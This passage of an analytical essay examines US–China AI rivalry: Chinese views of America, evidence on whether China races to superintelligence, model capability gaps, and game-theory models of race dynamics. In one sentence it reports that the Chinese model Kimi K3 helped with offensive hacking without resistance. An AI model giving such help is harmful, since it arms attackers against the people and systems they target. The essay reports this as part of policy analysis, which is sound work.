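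Chinese officials responded differently to a similar warning from Americans in September. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called on AI companies to slow frontier development, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). His response could be a bad-faith reading of a conciliatory proposal, or a fair reply to Amodei, who had combined the proposal with a warning about China.

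Some of the hostility in Chinese-language texts may also be messaging, aimed at Chinese citizens rather than foreigners. New Paradigms Forum's *Learning about China from its Narrative of America* argues that after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre the Party invested in anti-American threat stories to strengthen its legitimacy at home.

Americans who read Chinese texts closely can still disagree about them, because each reader must decide which texts reflect Beijing's aims. Scobell and He (2026) think Washington should take Beijing's stated aims seriously, because inferring them from Chinese capabilities alone leads to worst-case assumptions. An article in War on the Rocks also takes Chinese statements seriously but reaches a grimmer conclusion. It interprets a report by a think tank that belongs to China's Ministry of State Security as a strategy of struggling first to cooperate later on Beijing's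 terms.

### What students think

Opinion outside the government is harder to find. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) used student-only online forums to survey 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two leading universities. The survey asked whether AI would "be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61% disagreed and 26% agreed.

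Eighty percent of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% thought it could eventually threaten the human race. More opposed a six-month pause in large-scale development than supported one. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war and pandemics. So for most of them, fear of extinction was not a reason to want cooperation.

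Corvino and Li caution that students gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, and that support for cooperation and for government regulation matches official policy. But more students chose surveillance or loss of privacy as their top concern about AI than any other risk, which suggests that they were not simply repeating the Party line. The survey's larger gap is that it did not ask what students thought of the United States, since a person can believe that cooperation with a rival is necessary and still expect the rival to cheat.

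### Is it a mirror image?

If the mirror image were complete, both countries would make all five accusations in Bronfenbrenner's Cold War version. The table compares the American texts from the previous section with the Chinese texts in this one.

| Accusation against the other side | American texts | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Its government is the aggressor | Yes: China wants to displace the United States | Yes: Washington wants hegemony |
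| It exploits and deceives its own people | Yes: surveillance and repression | Rarely: the complaints are about American conduct abroad |
| Its people do not really support it | Rarely, though Amodei separates Chinese researchers from their government | Rarely |
| Nobody can trust it | Often: some expect China to cheat on any agreement | Partly: American motives are suspect, but officials ask for dialogue |
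| Its policy verges on madness | Rarely: they describe a deliberate strategy | Sometimes: Ding calls American alarm hysterical |

Only the first accusation clearly matches. Zhou also portrays the United States as less unified than the China portrayed by the commission that advises Congress. Zhou notes that the American military reportedly used generative AI to choose targets in Iran while the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and concludes that the American government is deeply divided over who should control AI.

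The two sides are more alike in what they want. White House adviser David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and Di wants the state to help Chinese AI spread in the same way. In November, a House committee accused China of trying to make other countries dependent on its models. Di's essay gives that accusation some support, but a scholar's recommendation is not government policy, and Washington also promotes its technology abroad.

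Modern Diplomacy's *U.S.–China Relations as Seen Through 2025 Security Documents* (2025) finds an asymmetry in the two governments' strategies. Beijing objects to what a stronger country is doing to it, describing American pressure as the greatest challenge to its peaceful development, while Washington describes China itself as a comprehensive, long-term challenge.

### Enemy image or imperialist image?

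That complaint is typical of a weaker state with an imperialist image of a stronger one. This image has deep roots in China. The Asan Forum's *China's Political Trajectory and Foreign Relations under the Influence of National Identity* describes how early Chinese nationalists defined their nation partly against the imperialist powers but felt ambivalent about them. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* connects China's approach to AI with the belief that science and technology rescued the country from foreign aggression. The military writers in the Lancaster study fit this pattern, since they thought the United States was trying to widen its lead but also admired its technology and methods.

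Image theory predicts that a government that sees its rival as imperialist will resist, usually without open conflict. In AI, that would mean building its own chips and looking for partners among other countries that resent American power. It might also suspect that an American offer to sell chips was meant to keep China dependent. Such a government would care a great deal about status, and Mao asked for an "equal-footed" and "non-discriminatory" environment for AI. These predictions are tentative because researchers have tested the enemy image more thoroughly than the imperialist one.

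The imperialist image also depends on China seeing itself as weaker, and this may be changing. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), an August *China Daily* article, describes a growing perception that China is "no longer merely catching up". If Chinese leaders came to see the United States as an equal and still thought it hostile, they would hold an enemy image of it, and the theory would predict containment and deterrence.

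Some writers are even less impressed with the United States. Ding called it an "old hegemon struggling to face a new world". The scholar Jiang Yuhao argued this autumn that heavy American spending on AI has not raised productivity much outside the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Seeing America as powerful but in decline would be closer to the degenerate image, which encourages a state to press for gains. Chinese success in AI could therefore make Beijing harder to deal with even if American behaviour did not change.

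### Which side turned hostile first?

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (August 2026) traces how the American and Chinese governments' views of each other changed from 2001 to 2025. The researchers used Google's AI model Gemini to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents by how each side described the other. They found that American discourse became adversarial in March 2018 and stayed that way, and that Chinese discourse did the same in May 2019. The documents cover the whole relationship, not only AI.

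In a further test, earlier confrontational statements by the United States predicted Chinese hostility, but Beijing's descriptions of its own nationalism, capabilities and interests did not. This supports the spiral model.

The usual way to test for this kind of prediction is a Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger. A simple version is

$$C_t = a + b\,C_{t-1} + c\,U_{t-1} + e_t$$

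Here $C_t$ is the hostility of Chinese statements in period $t$, $U_{t-1}$ is the hostility of American statements in the previous period, and $e_t$ is what the model does not explain. Chinese hostility tends to persist, which $b$ captures. If $c$ is above zero, American statements help to predict Chinese ones even after accounting for this persistence. Because the American statements came first, they cannot have been replies to the Chinese statements they help to predict.

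But American statements could precede Chinese hostility without causing it, because they usually came alongside other American actions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), in the six months before its analysis Washington had put tariffs on billions of dollars of Chinese goods, tightened its reviews of foreign investment and extradited an alleged Chinese spy from Belgium, and Vice President Mike Pence had given a very hostile speech. In May 2019, the month of the Chinese turn, Washington raised tariffs again and restricted sales of American technology to Huawei. If Washington announces a tariff and gives a harsh speech in the same week, and Chinese ministries take a month to react, the speech will predict Chinese hostility in the model even if Beijing cared only about the tariff.

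The finding that China's view of itself predicted nothing is also less conclusive than it looks. The Jamestown Foundation's *CNP Part III* argues that China's more assertive foreign policy in the 2010s followed official assessments that it had become the world's second most powerful country. Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) finds that Chinese AI policy has moved with Beijing's view of its own technological and economic position. Such judgments change over years, so they are poor predictors of the day language hardens. They could still explain why Beijing answered American hostility in 2019 in a way it might not have in 2001.

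The dates also reflect what governments wrote, which can change before or after their leaders' beliefs do. Beijing may have distrusted Washington long before May 2019 and kept its language mild while it hoped for a trade deal. Washington's shift also had its own causes, possibly including Chinese conduct such as building military bases in the South China Sea. Washington's language changed first, but that does not show that Washington started the conflict.

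Researchers could get better evidence by studying the effects of American rhetoric and American policy separately. They could look for harsh speeches that came with no new restrictions, and for restrictions that officials introduced quietly. If Chinese language hardened after the speeches alone, American rhetoric would be part of the cause. If it hardened only after the restrictions, gentler speeches would probably achieve little while the export controls remained.

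## Is China in fact racing to superintelligence?

Americans who fear that China will reach superintelligence first usually claim both that Chinese laboratories are close enough to win and that the Chinese government is trying to win so that it can dominate everyone else. If both claims are right, the hostile picture of China is accurate on the points that matter most, and softening it would be a mistake. If Chinese laboratories are close but Beijing has no such plan, the United States has a strong competitor, which is a more ordinary problem.

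### What racing would look like

China is racing in the loose sense that its government wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. Judging by how *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the strong form of the race narrative, a government in such a race would also have to expect superintelligence within a few years, believe that a small lead would then become decisive, and be confident of keeping the system under its own control.

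A government that believed all this would probably gather scarce chips in a few laboratories, spend heavily on them, keep their results secret, and treat everyday business uses of AI as secondary. Outsiders can look for signs of each.

### The case that the race is a fiction

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, makes the best-known case against the strong narrative. It concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). Ó hÉigeartaigh grants that AI may at some point allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely, but disputes that Beijing already thinks this way and is acting on it.

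The main evidence comes from Chinese government plans. The AI+ Initiative of 2025 is the government's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, and Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. Officials modelled it on the Internet+ initiative of 2015, and it aims to spread AI through industry, lift the economy and cope with an ageing population. In *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026), VandeHei gives the target as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, and notes that the United States has nothing like it. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries gain more from such technologies by using them widely than by having them first.

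China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording to mean that officials have not settled on an approach. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is also closer to "general-purpose AI", and suggests a technology that is useful in many fields more than one that outperforms people. But the plan mentions AI 52 times, five times as often as the previous plan did, and gives computing power its own chapter. This is strong evidence that Beijing cares a great deal about AI, but the plan is weaker evidence that it doesn't care about AGI.

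Transformer also reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led effort to build AGI. China's chips are instead spread across many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. A government in a hurry would be unlikely to divide scarce chips this way. But Washington hasn't pooled American companies' chips either, and few people conclude that those companies aren't racing. The lack of centralization is evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but not strong evidence about what DeepSeek or Alibaba is trying to build.

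The gap in AI spending between the United States and China is large. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as summarized in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised a total of about $2 billion when Transformer compared it with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. That comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Zhipu is small. Alibaba, a much richer company, promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, more than $50 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Private investment figures also exclude state money, which matters more in China.

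Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, which would be strange if they thought those models were the key to world domination. Rendall and colleagues also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own export controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, so even the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in an all-out race.

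### The case that the race is real

People who think China is racing can cite statements by Chinese executives. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Alibaba among the companies aiming for superintelligence, but the news report it cites for this is about AGI.

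In 2026 Chinese developers also went beyond copying American chatbots and began to talk openly about AI that improves itself, the step that is supposed to make a lead permanent. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that in March Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, told an audience full of policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She said developers could already see an "actionable path" to it. By November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling self-improvement "a very plain idea".

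Some Chinese academics describe the stakes in terms similar to those of Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to race. In July Huang Ping, an assistant dean at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, called the AI contest with the United States a "knockout game" and warned that China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Laura Zhou, 2026) reports that Huang wanted Beijing to move basic AI research from state universities to leading technology companies. His warning is among the strongest from a Chinese scholar, but he was also complaining that the system was too bureaucratic to win and that the government had not yet done what winning would take.

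The military evidence comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a hawkish Washington think tank whose report *Red Lines* (2026) argues that China's advanced AI threatens American security. The Chinese website Huxiu published a translation in September and warned readers that the report reflected American thinking, not objective fact. CNAS judges that the leading Chinese models are already good enough to help analyze intelligence and plan operations, but that their energy use and slow responses have kept the armed forces from using them widely. It also worries about biology, because DeepSeek's R1 model scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills on which people averaged 22.6%.

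These are good reasons to worry about Chinese AI, but they are not evidence of a race to superintelligence, since a state that expected AI to develop slowly would want help with war planning just as much. The United States uses AI for the same purposes.

Critics also often accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a better one. This is much cheaper than developing a model from scratch. A company that does it secretly with an American model may be breaking that model's terms of service, and the practice helps explain how Chinese developers stay so close to American ones with so little money. But a laboratory that learns from another's answers will usually remain behind it, so heavy distillation is more typical of a company that wants a good, cheap product than of one planning to pull ahead permanently.

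State support for chips is better evidence of ambition. Beijing gave its third national chip fund 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024, and Huawei receives state-directed help to become China's Nvidia. But China would need those chips both to develop advanced AI at any scale and to use AI throughout its economy while Washington controls the supply, so the support fits either aim.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describes what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI". Even the most influential advocate of an American sprint was predicting a Chinese one rather than describing one already under way. The evidence since then shows more ambitious Chinese companies and a more attentive government, but no mobilization.

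### How far behind are Chinese models?

Capability is easier to measure than ambition, though the published figures look contradictory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), runs its own tests. Others report the gap between the US and China as a percentage, including the state newspaper China Daily in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and Bloomberg Intelligence in an analysis described in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Ahmed (2026) gives the most pessimistic recent forecast for China in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

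| Source | Date | Estimated gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models from 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Index of many benchmarks |
| Stanford AI Index, in Caixin Global | April 2026 | 2.7% | Performance of each country's top model |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May | Performance scores |
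| CNAS, in Huxiu | By September 2026 | 3 to 12 months | Review of Chinese models |
| VandeHei | September 2026 | About half a year | Consensus of experts who spoke to Axios |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Around 3% | Performance of top models |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Forecast |

American and Chinese models can be a few percentage points apart on a test and still be many months apart in development. If an American model solves 97% of the problems and a Chinese model solves 94%, the gap is only three points, but the Chinese model fails twice as often, and its developers might need many months to halve its failures. Small percentage gaps therefore make the contest look closer than it is, which suits both Chinese state media and Americans who want money for a race.

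CAISI avoids this problem by using a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model is $d$ points ahead of another, then

$$\frac{\text{odds for the stronger model}}{\text{odds for the weaker model}} = 10^{d/400}$$

On a task that the weaker model solves half the time, a model 200 points ahead succeeds about 76% of the time. CAISI can estimate a Chinese model's lag in months by finding when the trend line for the best American models passed its score. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used nine benchmarks in five areas, from cybersecurity to mathematics. Two of the nine used problems that developers could not have trained on, which guards against high scores from models that have already seen the answers.

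The gap is also hard to measure in months. AI companies release models at irregular intervals, and scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that the answer depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next better American model, the next worse one, or a smooth line through all of them. It also depends on the date one counts from. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145.05 on Epoch's index, about level with OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI had released o4-mini and the slightly better o3 in April 2025, so the Chinese model was just under seven months behind. The gap is ten and a half months if one counts from the announcement of o3, which Epoch dates to December 2024.

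A lag in months can also shrink while the gap in ability grows. When Kimi K2 Thinking appeared, the best American model led it by about five points on Epoch AI's index. In Epoch's later comparison, the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed models since January 2026 by an average of only four months, but eight points. The comparison is rough, because the five-point lead is a snapshot and the later figures are averages, and not all downloadable models are Chinese. Still, if American progress speeds up, as the strong form predicts, a steady lag of half a year will mean a widening gap in ability.

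In July 2026 a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, beat the leading American models in front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences. The result seemed to overturn all these estimates, and Axios covered it under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But government testers at CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found the model well behind the best American models at developing software exploits, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. It could still do harm, since it helped with offensive hacking without any resistance. CAISI warns that the estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is uncertain because it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

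Distillation may explain the uneven results. American companies train their public models to refuse many hacking requests, so a developer who trains a model on their answers would get many examples of good web pages but few of working exploits.

In late 2026, the best Chinese models are probably six to nine months behind overall, nearly level in some kinds of coding and much further behind in offensive hacking. All these figures describe models that outsiders can test, and none directly measures how well a model does AI research, the ability the strong form depends on.

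### Unable or unwilling?

Chinese companies use far less computing power than American ones. This may be because they don't want to bet everything on ever larger models, or because they want to but lack the chips.

Epoch estimates that xAI, in the United States, used about $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 3, while Moonshot, in China, used about $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ to train Kimi K2 Thinking, roughly one-eightieth as many. Kimi K2 Thinking came out nine months later and scored higher. This supports Kyle Chan's view in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are racing for efficiency, adoption and integration with physical machines. Chan attributes this to both industry constraints and government policy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would not make sense for Chinese laboratories to stake everything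 on scale, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital.

Some Chinese scientists would doubt the American approach even if they had the chips. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks real AGI must have a body and deal with the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, thinks so too. China would have trouble agreeing to race for AGI while its leading scientists disagree about what it is.

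Smuggling suggests that a chip shortage is a large part of the explanation. American prosecutors have charged several groups with sending banned Nvidia chips to China, and buyers would be unlikely to pay smugglers' prices if they had enough chips. But smuggling does not show who wanted the chips or why, since a company serving millions of customers needs advanced chips as badly as one training a giant model.

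Money may become less of a constraint. CAISI's (2026) assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model notes that Zhipu was worth $7 billion when it went public in January and $65 billion by 17 July, although its revenue the year before was only $105 million. Zhipu planned a second listing to raise more. Electricity is not scarce either. VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. If better Chinese chips also arrive, outsiders will learn a good deal from whether companies use them to train much larger models or to serve more customers. For now, low spending is consistent with either explanation.

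### Why the evidence does not settle what Beijing wants

Governments don't publish all their plans. In 1943, the United States did not publicly announce that it planned to build an atomic bomb. A Chinese plan that leaves out AGI is therefore only weak evidence that China isn't racing to superintelligence. The formula from the worked example of a rival's safety research can be used to estimate the effect of such an omission. If an analyst starts with a 30% estimate that Beijing is secretly racing, and assumes that a government hiding a race would leave AGI out of the AI+ Initiative 60% of the time and one with no such aim would do so 90% of the time, the omission lowers the estimate only to 22%.

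Conduct is harder to fake than official language, because officials can easily omit a word, while moving hundreds of thousands of chips would upset many companies and leave traces. As an illustration, suppose a racing government could hide the pooling of its chips 30% of the time, and outsiders would correctly see no pooling 95% of the time when there was none. An analyst who put the chance that China is racing at 30% should then lower it to about 12% after seeing no pooling.

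Beijing uses its public plans to tell provincial officials and companies what to do, and thousands of people are now introducing AI into factories and hospitals as a result. A secret superintelligence programme could exist alongside this work, but it would compete for the same chips and engineers.

China's plans could also change, and the Five-Year Plan's promise to "explore" allows for that. Rendall and colleagues, who think China is not racing now, warn that it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. A description of Chinese policy that is accurate in 2026 could be out of date a year later, especially if Chinese leaders come to believe an American laboratory is close to self-improving AI.

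China could also want to lead in AI without seeking domination. VandeHei thinks both governments believe that the country with the most powerful AI will set global standards and win the coming decades economically and militarily. A state can act on that belief for years without expecting a single decisive moment. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that even if American companies reached superintelligence first, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, much as the Soviet Union followed the United States with the atomic bomb. On that view, no single moment decides the race, and a government that fell a few months behind would keep competing.

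Chinese companies seem to take a similar position. jacquesthibs describes them as convinced that AGI is coming but not yet convinced about superintelligence. The Party's warnings are also evidence against a race. The November essay in *Qiushi* suggests that some officials sincerely worry that AI could slip out of human control. Officials with that worry lack the confidence that a race for decisive advantage requires. Fear does not always stop a government, however, and American executives have kept building AI despite voicing the same fear.

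As of the end of 2026, it is most likely that Chinese companies are competing to build AGI from several months behind, while the government is trying to spread AI through the economy and end its dependence on foreign chips. The government probably has not decided to race for superintelligence. The evidence about the companies is good, but the judgment about the government deserves only moderate confidence, because it relies on public documents and on the absence of signs of a race, which a capable state might hide.

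An analyst could decide now what evidence would overturn that judgment. An order that made the major companies hand their chips to one project would be strong evidence of a race. So would simultaneous official instructions to several leading laboratories to stop publishing, or state funding for a single laboratory on the scale of the largest American ones. A Chinese company's announcement of a self-improving model would be much weaker evidence, because American companies are working on the same thing for commercial reasons. If Beijing let foreign experts see how its largest data centres divide their work between training and serving customers, that would be good evidence against a race, but no government has yet offered such access.

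## Does race language speed up the race?

China's government probably has not decided to race for superintelligence. American officials who say it has could still help cause such a race, because each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory can show how much those expectations could affect governments' choices, but only the record of actual decisions can show whether race language has changed anything.

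### A trust dilemma in numbers

Suppose two governments must each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. The table shows the payoffs for one government, and they are the same for its rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 | 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint but prefers racing if it expects the other to race. Let $p$ be the chance, in the government's view, that the rival will hold back. Restraint is worth $4p$ on average and racing is worth $3p + (1-p)$, so restraint pays when

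$$4p > 1 + 2p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A government that puts the chance at 60% holds back, because 2.4 is better than 2.2.

Now suppose its officials come to see the rival as an enemy. Coming second to a friendly country would be a disappointment, but coming second to an enemy might mean taking its orders, so they change the 0 in the table to −4. Restraint now pays only when

$$4p - 4(1-p) > 1 + 2p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{5}{6}$$

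The government that was 60% sure of its rival now races. It would race even if it were 80% sure.

An enemy image therefore lowers $p$, since officials who expect bad faith expect the rival to cheat, and also raises the level that $p$ has to reach. Correcting only one of these effects may not be enough. Officials persuaded that the rival is 80% likely to hold back would race anyway if they still saw defeat as a catastrophe.

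The jump to 5/6 is somewhat too large, because a government that races can also lose, so fear of the enemy makes racing look worse as well as holding back. If the value of 1 for a mutual race in the table is the average of a win worth 2 and a loss worth 0, then changing the loss to −4 lowers that value to −1, and the threshold becomes 3/4.

Race language matters because the rival hears it too. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who reads that has little reason to expect American restraint, and so lowers their $p$. If Americans then notice China speeding up, they lower their $p$ too. In this way, two governments that would both have settled for 4 can end up with 1.

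If the payoff for racing against a rival that holds back were 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, by exactly one point at every value of $p$. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance could not help unless something such as penalties for cheating also changed the payoffs. An enemy image might raise the payoff for racing this much if officials put a high enough value on beating the enemy.

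### Which game is it?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They reach this conclusion from the premises of people who want to race, namely that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

One consequence is a risk of war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, a state that was falling behind would have reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely because it would need enormous data centres. Or the rivals might think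 they could still win, which would require the race to be close.

The last possibility undermines a popular argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down at the critical moment and work on safety. But a rival might attack if the lead grew large enough to allow this, and any lead too small to provoke an attack would leave little time for safety.

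Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even without a war. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, and developers are most likely to lose control of it when it does. Whoever controlled such a system could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones, so an American victory might not preserve American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. (The paper's table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best in every case and contradict the text.) If $p$ is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint has the higher expected payoff when $10p > 1 + p$, which means $p$ must be above 1/9, or about 11%. If officials thought holding back alone was as bad as mutual restraint was good, and so valued it at −10, $p$ would have to be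 above about 58%. Katzke and Futerman argue for the order of the payoffs, not their size, but a government can't work out how much trust it needs from the order alone.

They also concede that a frightened state might rationally gamble. In their example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If Chinese dominance is as bad as losing control, the United States should build. But if Americans thought Chinese dominance only a third as bad as human extinction, the same probabilities would favour restraint. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this way of thinking to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and say it could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

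Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a less hopeful result. In their model for the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much work for the Pentagon, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses either a careful pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The country that gets there first receives $A$, and the other receives a smaller amount $B$. A careful country racing a hasty one still comes first with probability $x$, which is less than half. If either country hurries, both pay a cost $c$, which stands for dangers such as an AI that escapes control. A country that hurries while the other is careful gains

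$$g = (0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

from its better chance of coming first, and loses $c$. If $g$ is larger than $c$, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If $g$ is smaller, it is what they call a coordination game, in which two careful countries have no reason to change course. Their payoffs imply that a careful pace then pays when $p > g/c$.

Suppose $A = 10$, $B = 4$, $x = 0.2$ and $c = 2.5$. Then the gain $g$ is 1.8, and a country should be careful if it is at least 72% sure that its rival will be. If an enemy image makes second place look worse, so that $B$ falls from 4 to 1, $g$ rises to 2.7. That is more than $c$, so the country should not be careful even if it is certain that its rival will be. In this model, a hostile enough picture of the rival can turn a problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma.

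In a further version, the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round, and they collect the ordinary benefits of AI until it does. Those benefits can hold a country back even when the temptation to hurry exceeds the risk, but they count for less when AGI seems close. The temptation weighs nineteen times as heavily against those benefits when officials think AGI is 50% likely to arrive in the next round as when they think it is 5% likely. American talk of a race often comes with the claim that AGI is near, and in this model that claim makes restraint harder even if nobody mentions China.

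*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disagrees about the effect of fearing defeat. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, and whoever builds it may lose control and bring disaster on everyone. If the risk of disaster is high enough, racing against a rival that has stopped is worse than stopping too. A 10% risk is enough if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both estimated the risk at 10% or more. How bad it would be to lose makes no difference here, because nobody can lose to a rival that has stopped.

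Fear of defeat still raises the amount of trust a state needs before it holds back. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20%, winning is worth 1 and disaster is worth −9. If defeat is worth −1, restraint is the better choice in this model when the rival is at least 44% likely to stop. If defeat is worth −4, the rival must be at least 67% likely to stop.

The models disagree mainly because they mean different things by restraint.

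| Model | What restraint means | Effect of fearing defeat more |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Neither state builds superintelligence | More trust needed |
| Abraham and colleagues | Both build AGI, but carefully | More trust needed, until no trust is enough |
| *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* | Neither side builds superintelligence | More trust needed, but the game stays the same |

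If both countries only slow down, one will still come second, so fear of the other gives each a constant reason to cheat. An agreement to stop removes that reason but requires much more of both countries. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds growing risks of misuse and loss of control to another RAND model and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

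In these models, hostile beliefs can cause a race between governments that would prefer not to have one, but the models don't show that this is happening. They also treat each country as one player choosing one speed. But in the United States, companies set most of the pace, and the government influences it mostly through regulation, chip policy and what it buys.

### Rules the race argument has opposed

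Opponents of AI regulation often argue that safety rules would let China win. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it: that the lead a country gains by deregulating will last, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that the extra speed does more for national security than the lost oversight would have.

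Abiri disputes all three claims. On the first, Abiri notes that the measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because small gaps in scores can hide a lag of many months, and in the strong form of the race narrative a few months might be decisive. On the second, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, but much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which may work differently. The third objection is the most persuasive. A model that helps a terrorist make a virus is dangerous whichever country built it, so winning the race does not remove the need for safeguards.

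A bad argument can still succeed in politics. To find out whether this one has, we have to ask what governments would have done without it.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Meta, Google and many investors opposed it. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that AI's importance for national security made regulation a federal matter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for anything risky. In his veto message, he also rejected the idea that California had no role in AI's national security implications.

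Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill even without the race argument. The companies would still have fought it because it exposed them to lawsuits, and as governor of the state where most of them are based, he would still have had to listen. The race argument gave opponents a public-spirited reason to add to their commercial ones.

Race language played a larger part in the attempt to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. That argument may have helped the moratorium pass the House, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with almost every Republican voting for removal.

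### The order that Trump postponed

The clearest case is the federal order on AI and cybersecurity. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch President Trump sign it on 21 May 2026, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that the order might get in the way of that lead.

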